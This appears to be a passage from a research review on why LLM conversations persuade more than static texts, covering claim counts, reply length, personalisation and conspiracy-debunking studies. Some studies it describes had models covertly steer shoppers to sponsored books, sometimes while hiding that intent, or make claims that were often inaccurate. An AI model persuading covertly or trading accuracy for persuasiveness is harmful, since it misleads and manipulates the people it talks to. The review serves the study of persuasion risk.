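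Alavi and colleagues tested real conversations with an LLM while also controlling the facts. They gave each participant one topic, recycling or public transport, in one of three formats: an essay by GPT-4.1, a chatbot or a game. All three covered the same five arguments, each with one supporting fact. After every reply in the chatbot and the game, software checked which facts were still missing and prompted the model to include them. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers.

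Only 43 people took part across all three formats, and these percentages represent 11 of 14 chatbot users and 4 of 14 essay readers. The difference is statistically significant (p = .012), but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 72 percentage points.

The measure is also weak. After the session, the researchers asked people whether the topic was now less, equally or more important to them. They did not have people rate its importance again and compare that with their earlier rating. Someone who had enjoyed the chat might say "more" out of politeness, and no participant in any format reported a decrease. Most participants already recycled or used public transport regularly, and many said the session had just reinforced what they thought.

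Other answers differed less between the formats. In both groups, 29% said they were now more likely to act. More chatbot users than essay readers (69% against 57%) said they now believed more strongly that recycling or public transport is effective, but the sample was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. The clear result therefore concerns how important the topic felt, which is different from agreement with a position.

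The topic might have felt more important to participants who chatted, even though the facts were the same, either because the chatbot asked them questions or because they spent longer on it. In one conversation, the chatbot told a participant that commuters save over $10,000 a year by using public transport, then asked what they would do with the money. The participant thought of a new laptop and phone. An essay can contain the same figure, but it won't get the reader to imagine spending the savings. The chats also lasted almost ten minutes on average, whereas essay readers could finish after one or three minutes (the paper gives both figures as the minimum).

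The game results make it harder to credit interaction in general. Players also typed or chose responses, and their sessions were longer than the chats, but only 14% said the topic had become more important. Several found the story unrealistic. If interaction does increase persuasion when the facts are constant, the effect probably depends on what people are asked to do.

### Experiments that match the setting

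Rahman and colleagues removed most of the differences in appearance and source that usually separate a live chat from a leaflet. Their 150 chat users and a comparison group of 50 saw the same screen, with messages from an "AI assistant" described as a "Thinking partner". The comparison group had no box to type in and read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had made by merging the output of the same three models.

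The experiment measured people's values. After reading about a dilemma and writing advice on it, participants answered questions about how much they cared about personal goals, such as success and independence, and social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. The people who had chatted shifted towards personal goals by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. The effect was small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had essentially vanished by the next task.

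Everyone dealt with an AI on the same screen, so neither the AI label nor the look of the page can explain the difference. The content still might, because the fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the live models could introduce others. The people who chatted also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on this part of the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of interaction from that of the extra time. Among the chat users, those who received more words did not shift more, which is evidence against the amount of text as the cause, but not against particular ideas that came up only in the chats.

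The result shows that a conversation can influence people more than an AI text on the same subject, even when the AI is not trying to influence them. It provides little evidence about deliberate persuasion, because the models had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value, and nobody had set out to change people's personal goals.

A shopping study tested the opposite possibility, that a chat has little effect until the AI starts to persuade. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book to receive. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five LLMs, which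 displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. A further group used the same chat, except that the model had instructions to persuade them to pick a sponsored book. The table shows how many did:

| | Neutral descriptions | Active persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Chat with an LLM | 26.8% | 61.2% |

Moving from a search page to a neutral chat added 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4. In a separate condition, the model also had to hide its intention, and the figure dropped to 40.7%. The chat window was the same in all three chat conditions, so most of the difference came from what the model wrote.

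The study shows that a chat without persuasion does little, but conversation could still make persuasion more effective. The empty cell in the table is the condition that would measure this advantage. Salvi and colleagues did not test a search page with the model's sales pitches printed beside the sponsored books. If 60% of people had chosen a sponsored book from such a page, the words would explain nearly the whole effect. If only 35% had, most of the effect would depend on delivering those words in a chat.

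### The comparison still missing

Research on writing assistants comes close to comparing the same words in interactive and static form. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested an AI that offered biased autocomplete suggestions while people wrote about social issues. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and they moved more than when people saw the suggestions as static text. This is good evidence that how people receive words can matter, as well as the words themselves. But an autocomplete tool does not answer objections or hold a conversation, and it gets people to put the suggested views into their own writing, which a persuasive chatbot need not do.

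No published experiment appears to have measured C − R for an LLM that is trying to persuade. Measuring it would require randomly assigning some people to talk to the model and others to read the transcripts of those conversations, then measuring both groups' attitudes in the same way. The separate contributions of fit, writing and a responsive partner are also unknown, because the experiments that control the information either leave out free conversation or let several of these factors vary together.

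The size of R − T is just as uncertain, although the vaccine and food experiments suggest that extra information can explain much of chatbots' apparent advantage. Researchers can test the role of information without transcripts by keeping the conversation live and varying how much information the AI gives. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they slowed an AI down in their comparison with expert human persuaders.

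## The amount of information delivered

The simplest explanation for why AI persuades more in conversation is that a chatbot tells people more than a short text does. If this is the main reason conversation persuades more, replies help by giving the AI more chances to inform, and a longer text with the same claims should persuade about as well.

### How researchers count claims

In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this idea by counting fact-checkable claims. These include statements such as "Rents here rose by 8% last year" but not opinions such as "everyone deserves a decent home." They used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages written by the AI models. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 of the messages. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, which means that the messages in which they found more claims were generally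 those in which GPT-4o did too.

Despite its name, claim density is the total number of claims in a conversation or message, not the number per word. A 2,000-word conversation with ten claims has a higher claim density than a 200-word message with eight.

### Evidence from eight strategies

The eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies in the British study led the models to make very different numbers of claims. These are the results of the third experiment, which included GPT-4.5:

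| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Average attitude afterwards (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Use the rhetoric of parliamentary debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Be as persuasive as you can | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |
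| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |

Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The instruction to focus on facts was 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and longer exchanges cannot explain the difference. People sent the GPT models about 5.5 messages when the models focused on facts, compared with 6.7 when they used deep canvassing.

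Models that tried to show that other people agreed are an exception in the table. They made almost three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction but persuaded slightly less (by 0.91 pp, p = .049). A figure about how many voters support a housing policy is as checkable as a figure about rents, but it may give people less reason to change their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in people's attitudes between conditions claim density explains. Each condition was one combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation. They predicted the number of claims in each condition, used those predictions to predict attitudes, and compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the conditions directly. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation across all conditions, and 75% among models whose developers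 had done their final training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not why one person changed their mind and another did not.

The number of claims explains another result from the same study less well. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for 0.35 pp, or 15% of the improvement. The chosen replies were presumably better in other ways, such as making stronger arguments.

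The 0.30 figure may also include more than the effect of one more claim. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies, which in turn changed the number of claims. But an instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more expert or stay closer to the subject, and the calculation counts any resulting benefit as an effect of the claims.

### Whether the counts add up

If each claim is worth 0.30 pp, a little division gives the number of extra claims that a conversation would need to produce the British advantage:

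GPT-4o: 2.94 / 0.30 ≈ 10 extra claims

GPT-4.5: 3.60 / 0.30 = 12 extra claims

The average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims in total. Conversations in the experiment with GPT-4o's text averaged about 4 claims across all models, and a separate round of conversations with GPT-4o alone averaged about 3. In the experiment with GPT-4.5's text, the average was about 9.3 across all models. Even if the texts contained no checkable claims at all, the conversations' claims would therefore be worth:

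GPT-4o: 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 pp, or about 40% of the advantage

GPT-4.5: 9.3 × 0.30 ≈ 2.8 pp, or about 78% of the advantage

A 200-word persuasive text almost certainly contains some claims, so the true shares should be lower. For example, if GPT-4.5's message contained five claims, the difference of 4.3 claims would account for 1.3 percentage points, or 36% of the advantage.

Miscounting is unlikely to be the reason this explanation falls short. If GPT-4o had missed half of all claims, the true counts would be twice as high, but the estimated persuasive effect of each claim would be half as large, so the total effect would stay the same.

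The number of claims seems unable to explain an advantage of 2.94 pp, even if the first few claims persuade more than later ones. In that case, a straight line would underestimate the gap between a text with few claims and a conversation with several, but a logarithmic curve fitted to the eight strategies in the GPT-4o experiment still gives only about 1.2 pp for each doubling of the number of claims. At that rate, a conversation would need more than five times as many claims as the text to have a 2.94 pp advantage. The average conversation contains about four claims, so the text would have to contain less than one.

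Conversations with few claims also persuaded well. The average conversation in the GPT-4.5 experiment moved people by about 10.6 pp. Conversations that appealed to moral values contained about two claims each and moved people about 1.7 pp less, or roughly 9 pp. GPT-4.5's written message moved people by 6.9 pp. The comparison is rough because the 9 pp figure averages over several models, but it suggests that conversation has some advantage that the number of checkable claims does not explain.

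Part of that advantage could still come from information in a broader sense. The argument "New homes would let your children stay in the village" may be new to someone, even though it contains no fact to check. A conversation also has room for more arguments like this, which the software did not count.

### Slowing the AI down

The strongest test of the information hypothesis comes from the 2026 contest between AI and expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people for 18,978 text conversations across four experiments. In the first three, an AI or a human tried to persuade participants to support one of ten British policy positions. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

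The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions. The researchers selected some of the survey workers through a tournament, inviting roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

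The AI models were all instructed to provide information, the most effective strategy in the British study. They beat every group:

| Persuader | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited survey workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Survey workers selected by tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

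Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. Their persuasiveness did not rise significantly (p = .20).

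Before coaching, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI limited to human throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. It waited an average of 92 seconds before each reply, with a target average length of 51 words.

Models don't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day:

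Next day's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In the end, the slowed AI's replies averaged 55 words.

The limit reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), which eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The difference between the slowed AI and the debaters was 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from having more turns.

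The slowed AI said less in each turn than the unrestricted one. It made about 12 claims in roughly 350 words per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in about 1,900 words. The slowed AI made more claims per word, about one every 29 words compared with one every 52. If claims explain its poorer performance, their total number must matter more than their density.

### Length, speed and claims

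The throughput experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show that the number of claims alone caused the 4.2 pp difference. People who wait a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, and they have more time to think of objections. Testing one AI that sends long replies slowly and another that sends short replies quickly would help separate the effects of length and speed. Reply speed also has no direct equivalent in the comparison with a text, which arrives complete.

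People's ratings of their conversation partner suggest that information helps explain the AI's persuasiveness. The limit lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each on a 0 to 100 scale. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while human-likeness rose by 7.5. The limited AI was less persuasive even though it seemed more human. However, people may rate arguments more highly because they have just changed their minds, so the lower ratings could partly be a result of weaker persuasion rather than its cause.

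Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with different AI models. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. That is a close fit, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the groups differed in much more than the number of claims. For example, debating champions and survey workers presumably also differ in how well they choose arguments and how clearly they put them.

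An analysis of individual conversations further supports the comparison. AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly after adjustment for the number of claims. The estimated difference was 0.9 pp in the AI's favour when the slowed AI was excluded (p = .38) and 1.4 pp in the humans' favour when it was included (p = .07). In a model with both words and claims, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, which makes it less likely that they are just a stand-in for length. But individual claims were not assigned at random, and persuasion can also increase the number of claims, because someone who is warming to the AI's position may ask for more detail.

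The number of claims alone does not easily explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. Both replied slowly, but the AI made about 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6. If persuasion rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of claims, from the debaters' 4.6 to the unrestricted AI's 37, the slowed AI should have been about 1.9 pp ahead of the debaters, which is just outside the interval for the actual difference. The debaters apparently achieved more with each claim, or persuaded people in ways that counting claims does not measure.

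The loss also shows that the British figure of 0.30 pp per claim does not hold everywhere. The slowed AI made 25 fewer claims, which at that rate would have reduced its persuasive effect by 7.5 pp. The effect fell by only 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim, even if none of the loss came from the delay. Later claims in a conversation probably persuade less than earlier ones.

### Why number might matter

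Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more, but they cannot tell from their data which are right. The simplest is that each claim adds a little to the total effect. Someone who learns that the housing policy would lower rents, create building jobs and shorten the waiting list has three reasons to support it instead of one.

Another possibility is that most claims don't persuade a given person, but a longer list is more likely to include one that does. If each claim independently has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n claims works is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With an illustrative q of 10%, that chance is 41% for 5 claims, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37. Each added claim raises the chance by less, which fits the smaller effect per claim in the throughput experiment. If this explanation is right, an AI that was given a person's concerns in advance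 could persuade them with far fewer claims.

People might also be persuaded by the sheer number of claims. A reader who can't judge whether 20 figures about housing are right or relevant may conclude that a position with so much evidence is probably sound. If so, even irrelevant claims should make a message more persuasive, whereas they should do little under the other two explanations. An experiment could test this by adding true but irrelevant facts to some conversations.

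If persuading someone takes only one claim that fits them, a leaflet may be less persuasive than a conversation with the same claims, because the reader has to find that claim among the others.

### When asking for facts backfires

Newer models do not all become more persuasive when instructed to use information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage or about college fees for illegal immigrants. Some had a plain instruction to persuade, and others had the information prompt from the British study. The table shows how much each raised the share of people holding the chatbot's position, in percentage points:

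| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt made both GPT models much less persuasive. It seems to have helped Claude and Grok, but those gains were small enough to be due to chance. The GPT result is the opposite of what happened in the British study, where the March 2025 version of GPT-4o responded especially well. The prompt raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and made it more persuasive.

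To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Greater use of named sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with attitude change (0.007 points on a five-point scale for each step in the rating, 95% interval −0.013 to 0.026). Rebutting the person was associated with less change. Urging the person to act, for example by contacting a politician, was associated with more change. GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt.

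These associations may not be causal. A chatbot may suggest contacting a politician only once the person has started to agree, and argue hardest with people who resist. The ratings measure how prominent evidence was rather than how many claims the model made, so they don't directly contradict the British slope. But GPT-5 relied more on sources and numbers with the information prompt and persuaded less, so more evidence does not guarantee more persuasion, particularly if asking for it displaces something else the model does well.

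The same difficulty affects experiments that take facts away. In an election study, Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that this ban might make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the drop in persuasion would exaggerate the importance of facts.

### Taking rapport out of conspiracy dialogues

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20%. The model had instructions to persuade "very effectively" and received each person's written reasons and initial belief rating, so that it could rebut their particular evidence.

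The conversations combined facts, tailored replies and a lot of politeness. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, varied key features of such conversations across eight groups, with 1,297 participants and GPT-4. The conversations still reduced belief under most of the changes. David Rand, one of the original researchers, told Nieman Lab about a test in which the AI had instructions to present the facts without building rapport. It worked just as well, and Rand concluded that politeness was not the key.

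This is good evidence that an AI can change beliefs without much warmth. It is weaker evidence that the amount of information matters, since a few well-chosen facts might have worked as well as many. Conspiracy theories also often rest on specific factual claims, such as that fire cannot weaken steel, and one good rebuttal can remove much of their support. Opinions on housing policy depend more on people's values, so facts may change them less.

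### More claims, less accuracy

An AI that tries to supply more facts may supply less accurate ones. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. But the information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

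For that model, 25 claims at 62% accuracy would be about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 for ten claims at 78%. People talking to the fact-focused version received more true information, but also several times as much false information. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be the most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions used, the AI averaged 22.5 claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

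The evidence is mostly against the idea that false claims persuade better because a model can invent exactly the fact it needs. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was not significantly more persuasive than with the normal information prompt (−0.73 pp, p = .157). This was a weak test, however, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A more useful result is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to say more.

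Accuracy and persuasion can also change independently. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasion barely changed. A developer could therefore make a model more truthful without necessarily making it less persuasive.

The people being persuaded are unlikely to force that improvement. In the contest with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between the 13 groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This fits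 with people using quantity as a cue, but it would also happen if they considered every claim carefully and had no way to check it during the conversation.

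## Replies that depend on what the person said

A persuader who chooses claims well may not need many of them. In the contest with AI, the coached debaters matched the slowed-down model with fewer than half as many claims, perhaps because their claims suited the person better. An AI model can also fit its claims to the person in a conversation, since it receives the person's objection before it writes the next reply.

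### What makes an exchange interactive

In the 1980s the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli proposed that interactivity depends on how messages relate to earlier messages, regardless of the technology used. If two neighbours pin up notices without reading each other's, they are communicating in both directions but not interacting. If each answers the other's latest notice, their communication is reactive. Rafaeli called communication fully interactive only when later messages also take into account how earlier ones relate to each other.

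Suppose someone objects that new homes would bring traffic, and the model replies that the plan includes a bus route. The person says buses are no use to people who start work at six. The model then points out that the plan also has a cycle path to the industrial estate. This reply makes sense only given both the complaint about traffic and the problem with the buses.

S. Shyam Sundar, another communication researcher, separates three things that people call interactivity. One is the features of a medium, such as sliders and maps that zoom. Another is control over the source, where users choose or create the content themselves. The last is contingent exchange, in which each message depends on the ones before it. Four ways of presenting the housing policy show how these can come apart:

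| Format | Features | What the user controls | What the next words depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickable website | Maps, sliders, links | Which pages to open | The latest click |
| Question-and-answer page | Almost none | Which answers to read | Nothing, since everyone gets the same page |
| Scripted chatbot | Buttons in a chat window | Which questions to ask | The button pressed, and sometimes the earlier ones |
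| LLM | A text box | Any subject the person raises | Potentially everything written so far |

The LLM allows the most contingency, although the website has the most features. A reply is contingent if it would have been different had the person said something else. Two people who click "Traffic" for different reasons get the same web page, but an LLM can answer each of them differently.

An LLM's replies do not always depend on what the person said. If it answers every message about housing with the same five benefits, the person is in effect reading a leaflet. In Rahman and colleagues' study of personal dilemmas, one model gave different people very similar replies, which suggests that replies in real conversations can depend less on what the person said than they seem to.

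### How answering an objection could persuade

People who read an argument against their own view tend to think of objections, and a leaflet covers only those its author included. In a conversation, the person can state the objection that keeps them from agreeing, and the model can address it with a fact or a reason in its next reply.

The exchange also saves time. If someone already accepts that rents are too high, the model can skip that argument and move on to the point they dispute. The model can also clear up misunderstandings. If the person thinks "affordable homes" means homes for people on benefits, their next message will probably show it, and the model can explain the term. A reader with the same mistaken idea may misread the rest of the text.

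Replying to what the person said should give a conversation the largest advantage over short texts. Suppose there are ten equally common objections to the policy, each person has one main objection, and answering an objection takes 60 words. A 200-word text can answer three, so it addresses the main objection of 30% of its readers. A 600-word text can answer all ten. A conversation can answer anyone's main objection in about 60 words, once the person has said what it is.

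The advantage of replying to what the person said should therefore shrink as the text used for comparison gets longer. This fits the British results, where conversation was clearly more persuasive than 200-word texts, and the lack of a clear advantage over the 640-word message about bowel cancer. But the same pattern would appear if persuasion depended only on the amount of information, because longer texts contain more of it.

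People don't always know or admit why they oppose something, so the model may answer an objection that isn't their real reason. A rebuttal can also feel like being contradicted, which may be one reason people changed their views less when Chen, Kalla and Le's chatbots rebutted them more.

### Knowing who someone is

Personalisation by profile means adapting a message to information about the person, such as their age or the party they vote for. It doesn't require a conversation. Two 45-year-old homeowners who vote Conservative have the same profile on those points, but one may oppose a housing policy because of traffic and the other because of lost farmland. If a person says they are worried about traffic, a model can respond to that worry without knowing anything else about them.

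Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in the British study. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's first attitude rating and a written explanation of it. The other two added nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. One used all this information to train the model, and the other used it to select the most promising of several replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

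This small effect does not show that answering objections is useless, because everyone in the comparison had a live conversation. A person whose model knew nothing in advance could still bring up traffic in their first message. The experiment measured the value of knowing people's views before the conversation starts, when they were likely to reveal them anyway. The invented figures below show how that value could be small even if contingency mattered a great deal:

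| | Model knows nothing in advance | Model knows the person's reasons in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Static message | 7.0 pp | 9.5 pp |
| Conversation | 10.0 pp | 10.4 pp |

Here, knowing a person's reasons for their opinion adds 2.5 percentage points to the effect of a text but only 0.4 to that of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the difference within the bottom row. Argyle and colleagues found that microtargeted static messages did about as well as a generic text, but they gave their model facts such as age and religion, not the person's reasons.

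Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found what looks like a much larger benefit. They had 820 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4, with four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this profile had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it. When GPT-4 had no profile, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .31).

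The 81.7% and 21.3% are increases in the odds of moving towards the opponent, not in the number of people who did. If a third of those who debated a human moved towards their opponent, these increases would mean that about 48% moved towards the informed GPT-4 and about 38% towards the uninformed one.

Both figures also compare an AI with a human, so neither measures the effect of the profile alone. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.5, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds of success by roughly 50%. The published figures and group sizes imply a 95% interval of about 0.98 to 2.3 for this ratio. The benefit may be large, but the experiment narrowly fails to rule out zero benefit.

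The debate format may have made a profile unusually useful. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so some people had to argue for a position they didn't hold. Their arguments would have revealed little about their real doubts, whereas participants in the British study could give their own opinions. The opening turn was also for setting out arguments rather than responding, so GPT-4 had only the profile to help it tailor its opening to the person.

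*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested profiles in conversations with 813 participants in China. Each participant first told a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3 what worried them about genetically modified food, then asked one to five further questions. Across all groups, the average attitude rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

Giving the chatbot demographic facts about the person added 0.06 points compared with giving it no profile. Giving it the person's views on the risks added 0.11, and giving it both added 0.19. Only the combination was statistically significant (p = .031), and it would not be after a standard correction for three comparisons. Even if the 0.19 estimate is accurate, it is less than a quarter of the total rise of 0.85.

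Most of that rise could have come from answering people's concerns, but the experiment can't confirm this because Xi and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation and no group whose chatbot ignored their concerns. Some people may also have given a more favourable second rating because they guessed what the researchers hoped for.

### Chatbots with prepared answers

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and several colleagues, including Sacha Altay, developed chatbots that answered people's objections without using an LLM. For *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact* (2021), they surveyed French people's reasons for accepting or refusing COVID-19 vaccines and prepared 51 questions and answers. The Communication Initiative, in a summary with the same title, explains that users began with a choice of six questions and could then follow up on each answer. The chatbot's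 replies depended only on the question, so everyone who asked the same question got the same words.

The study had 701 participants and tested the French chatbot whose success Brand and Stafford later tried to explain. Among the 338 people in the chatbot group, the number with a positive attitude to the vaccines rose from 145 to 199. The chatbot may have done better than the short comparison text only because it gave people more information. The researchers included the short text mainly to check whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and did not intend to compare a chatbot with a long text.

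Altay and colleagues' chatbot on genetically modified food improved attitudes more than a short description of the technology or a statement that scientists agree the food is safe, but no more than a full list of the chatbot's arguments. People with the most negative attitudes at the start changed the most. Rebutting common objections thus seems to persuade even people who strongly disagree, but a text can do this too if its author knows the objections.

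Brand and Stafford's experiment with vaccine dialogues casts further doubt on the idea that each person has one decisive objection. Letting participants choose which four of 20 dialogues they saw was no more persuasive than showing them four at random. A random selection had a 20% chance of including any particular dialogue, whereas people who chose could make sure of seeing the one they most wanted. If only that dialogue could change someone's mind, choosing should have persuaded up to five times as many people.

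This result has other possible explanations. Even a random selection would often have been relevant, and people may have picked questions out of curiosity rather than worry. But Brand and Stafford had also predicted that choosing would make the material more engaging, and found no clear evidence that it did.

In marketing research, Ischen (2022) built chatbots for brands and tested them against interactive websites in *Persuasive agents*. People enjoyed the chatbots more and felt more strongly that communication went both ways, but overall the chatbots were no more persuasive. People liked the brands about as much in either case and were mostly no more likely to follow a chatbot's recommendation than a website's.

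People who felt more strongly that they were in a two-way exchange had a better opinion of the chatbot but a worse one of the brand it recommended. Ischen suggests that interacting may make consumers more critical of advertising. The result shows that people can find a conversation more interactive without being more persuaded by it. However, these chatbots were built before ChatGPT, and the websites also responded to what people clicked, so we can't infer how a modern LLM would compare with a static message.

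### Evidence that only one person believes

Prepared answers work only if someone can predict the objections. This is difficult with conspiracy theories, because people may believe the same theory for different reasons. Nieman Lab published part of a conversation with one participant in the 2024 conspiracy study, who believed that aliens had been at a mall in Miami. The participant asked why so many police officers would turn up for a fight among juveniles. A general article about aliens would probably not have mentioned this. After the conversation with the AI, the participant's belief fell from 78 to 12 on a 0 to 100 scale, a far larger change than average.

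Costello, Pennycook and Rand designed the study around such differences. They suspected that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed because the arguments were too general. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, each participant described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, the participant rated how likely it was to be true, and the model then argued against it for three rounds. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

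A control group talked to the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Compared with this group, the debunking conversations reduced belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

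Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than the researchers had thought, if it relates to what people actually believe. Earlier work seems to support this. The manuscript cites an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations for previous interventions against conspiracy beliefs, while its own two experiments had effects of 1.15 and 0.79. But many of the earlier interventions had a different aim, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general, or tested people who did not already believe the theory.

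The experiments also did not isolate the benefit of a tailored reply. The AI's replies were often hundreds of words long, while the control group received no arguments against their theory. The 16.8 points therefore include the effects of everything the AI contributed, including the facts, their number, the quality of the writing and the fit to the person's evidence. To measure the effect of fit alone, the researchers would have needed another group that received equally detailed arguments against the same theory, written in response to someone else's evidence. They acknowledge that they could not establish which psychological process changed people's minds.

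Even the exchange may have contributed less than it appears. The model received each person's evidence at the start, so its first reply could already rebut that evidence. If that reply produced most of the effect, a single tailored letter might have persuaded people almost as well as three rounds of conversation, but the study did not test one.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied 789 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, such as that it had been staged. Some had a five-turn conversation with an LLM that tried to reduce this belief. The others read a fact sheet about the attack or talked to an LLM about something else. Belief fell by 0.38 standard deviations more in the persuasive conversations than in the other two groups combined.

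Part of the comparison group read nothing about the attack, so that figure doesn't measure the advantage of conversation over text. A fact sheet can also describe what happened without explaining why a particular rumour is wrong. The LLM may therefore have done better because it included arguments that an author could have added to the text.

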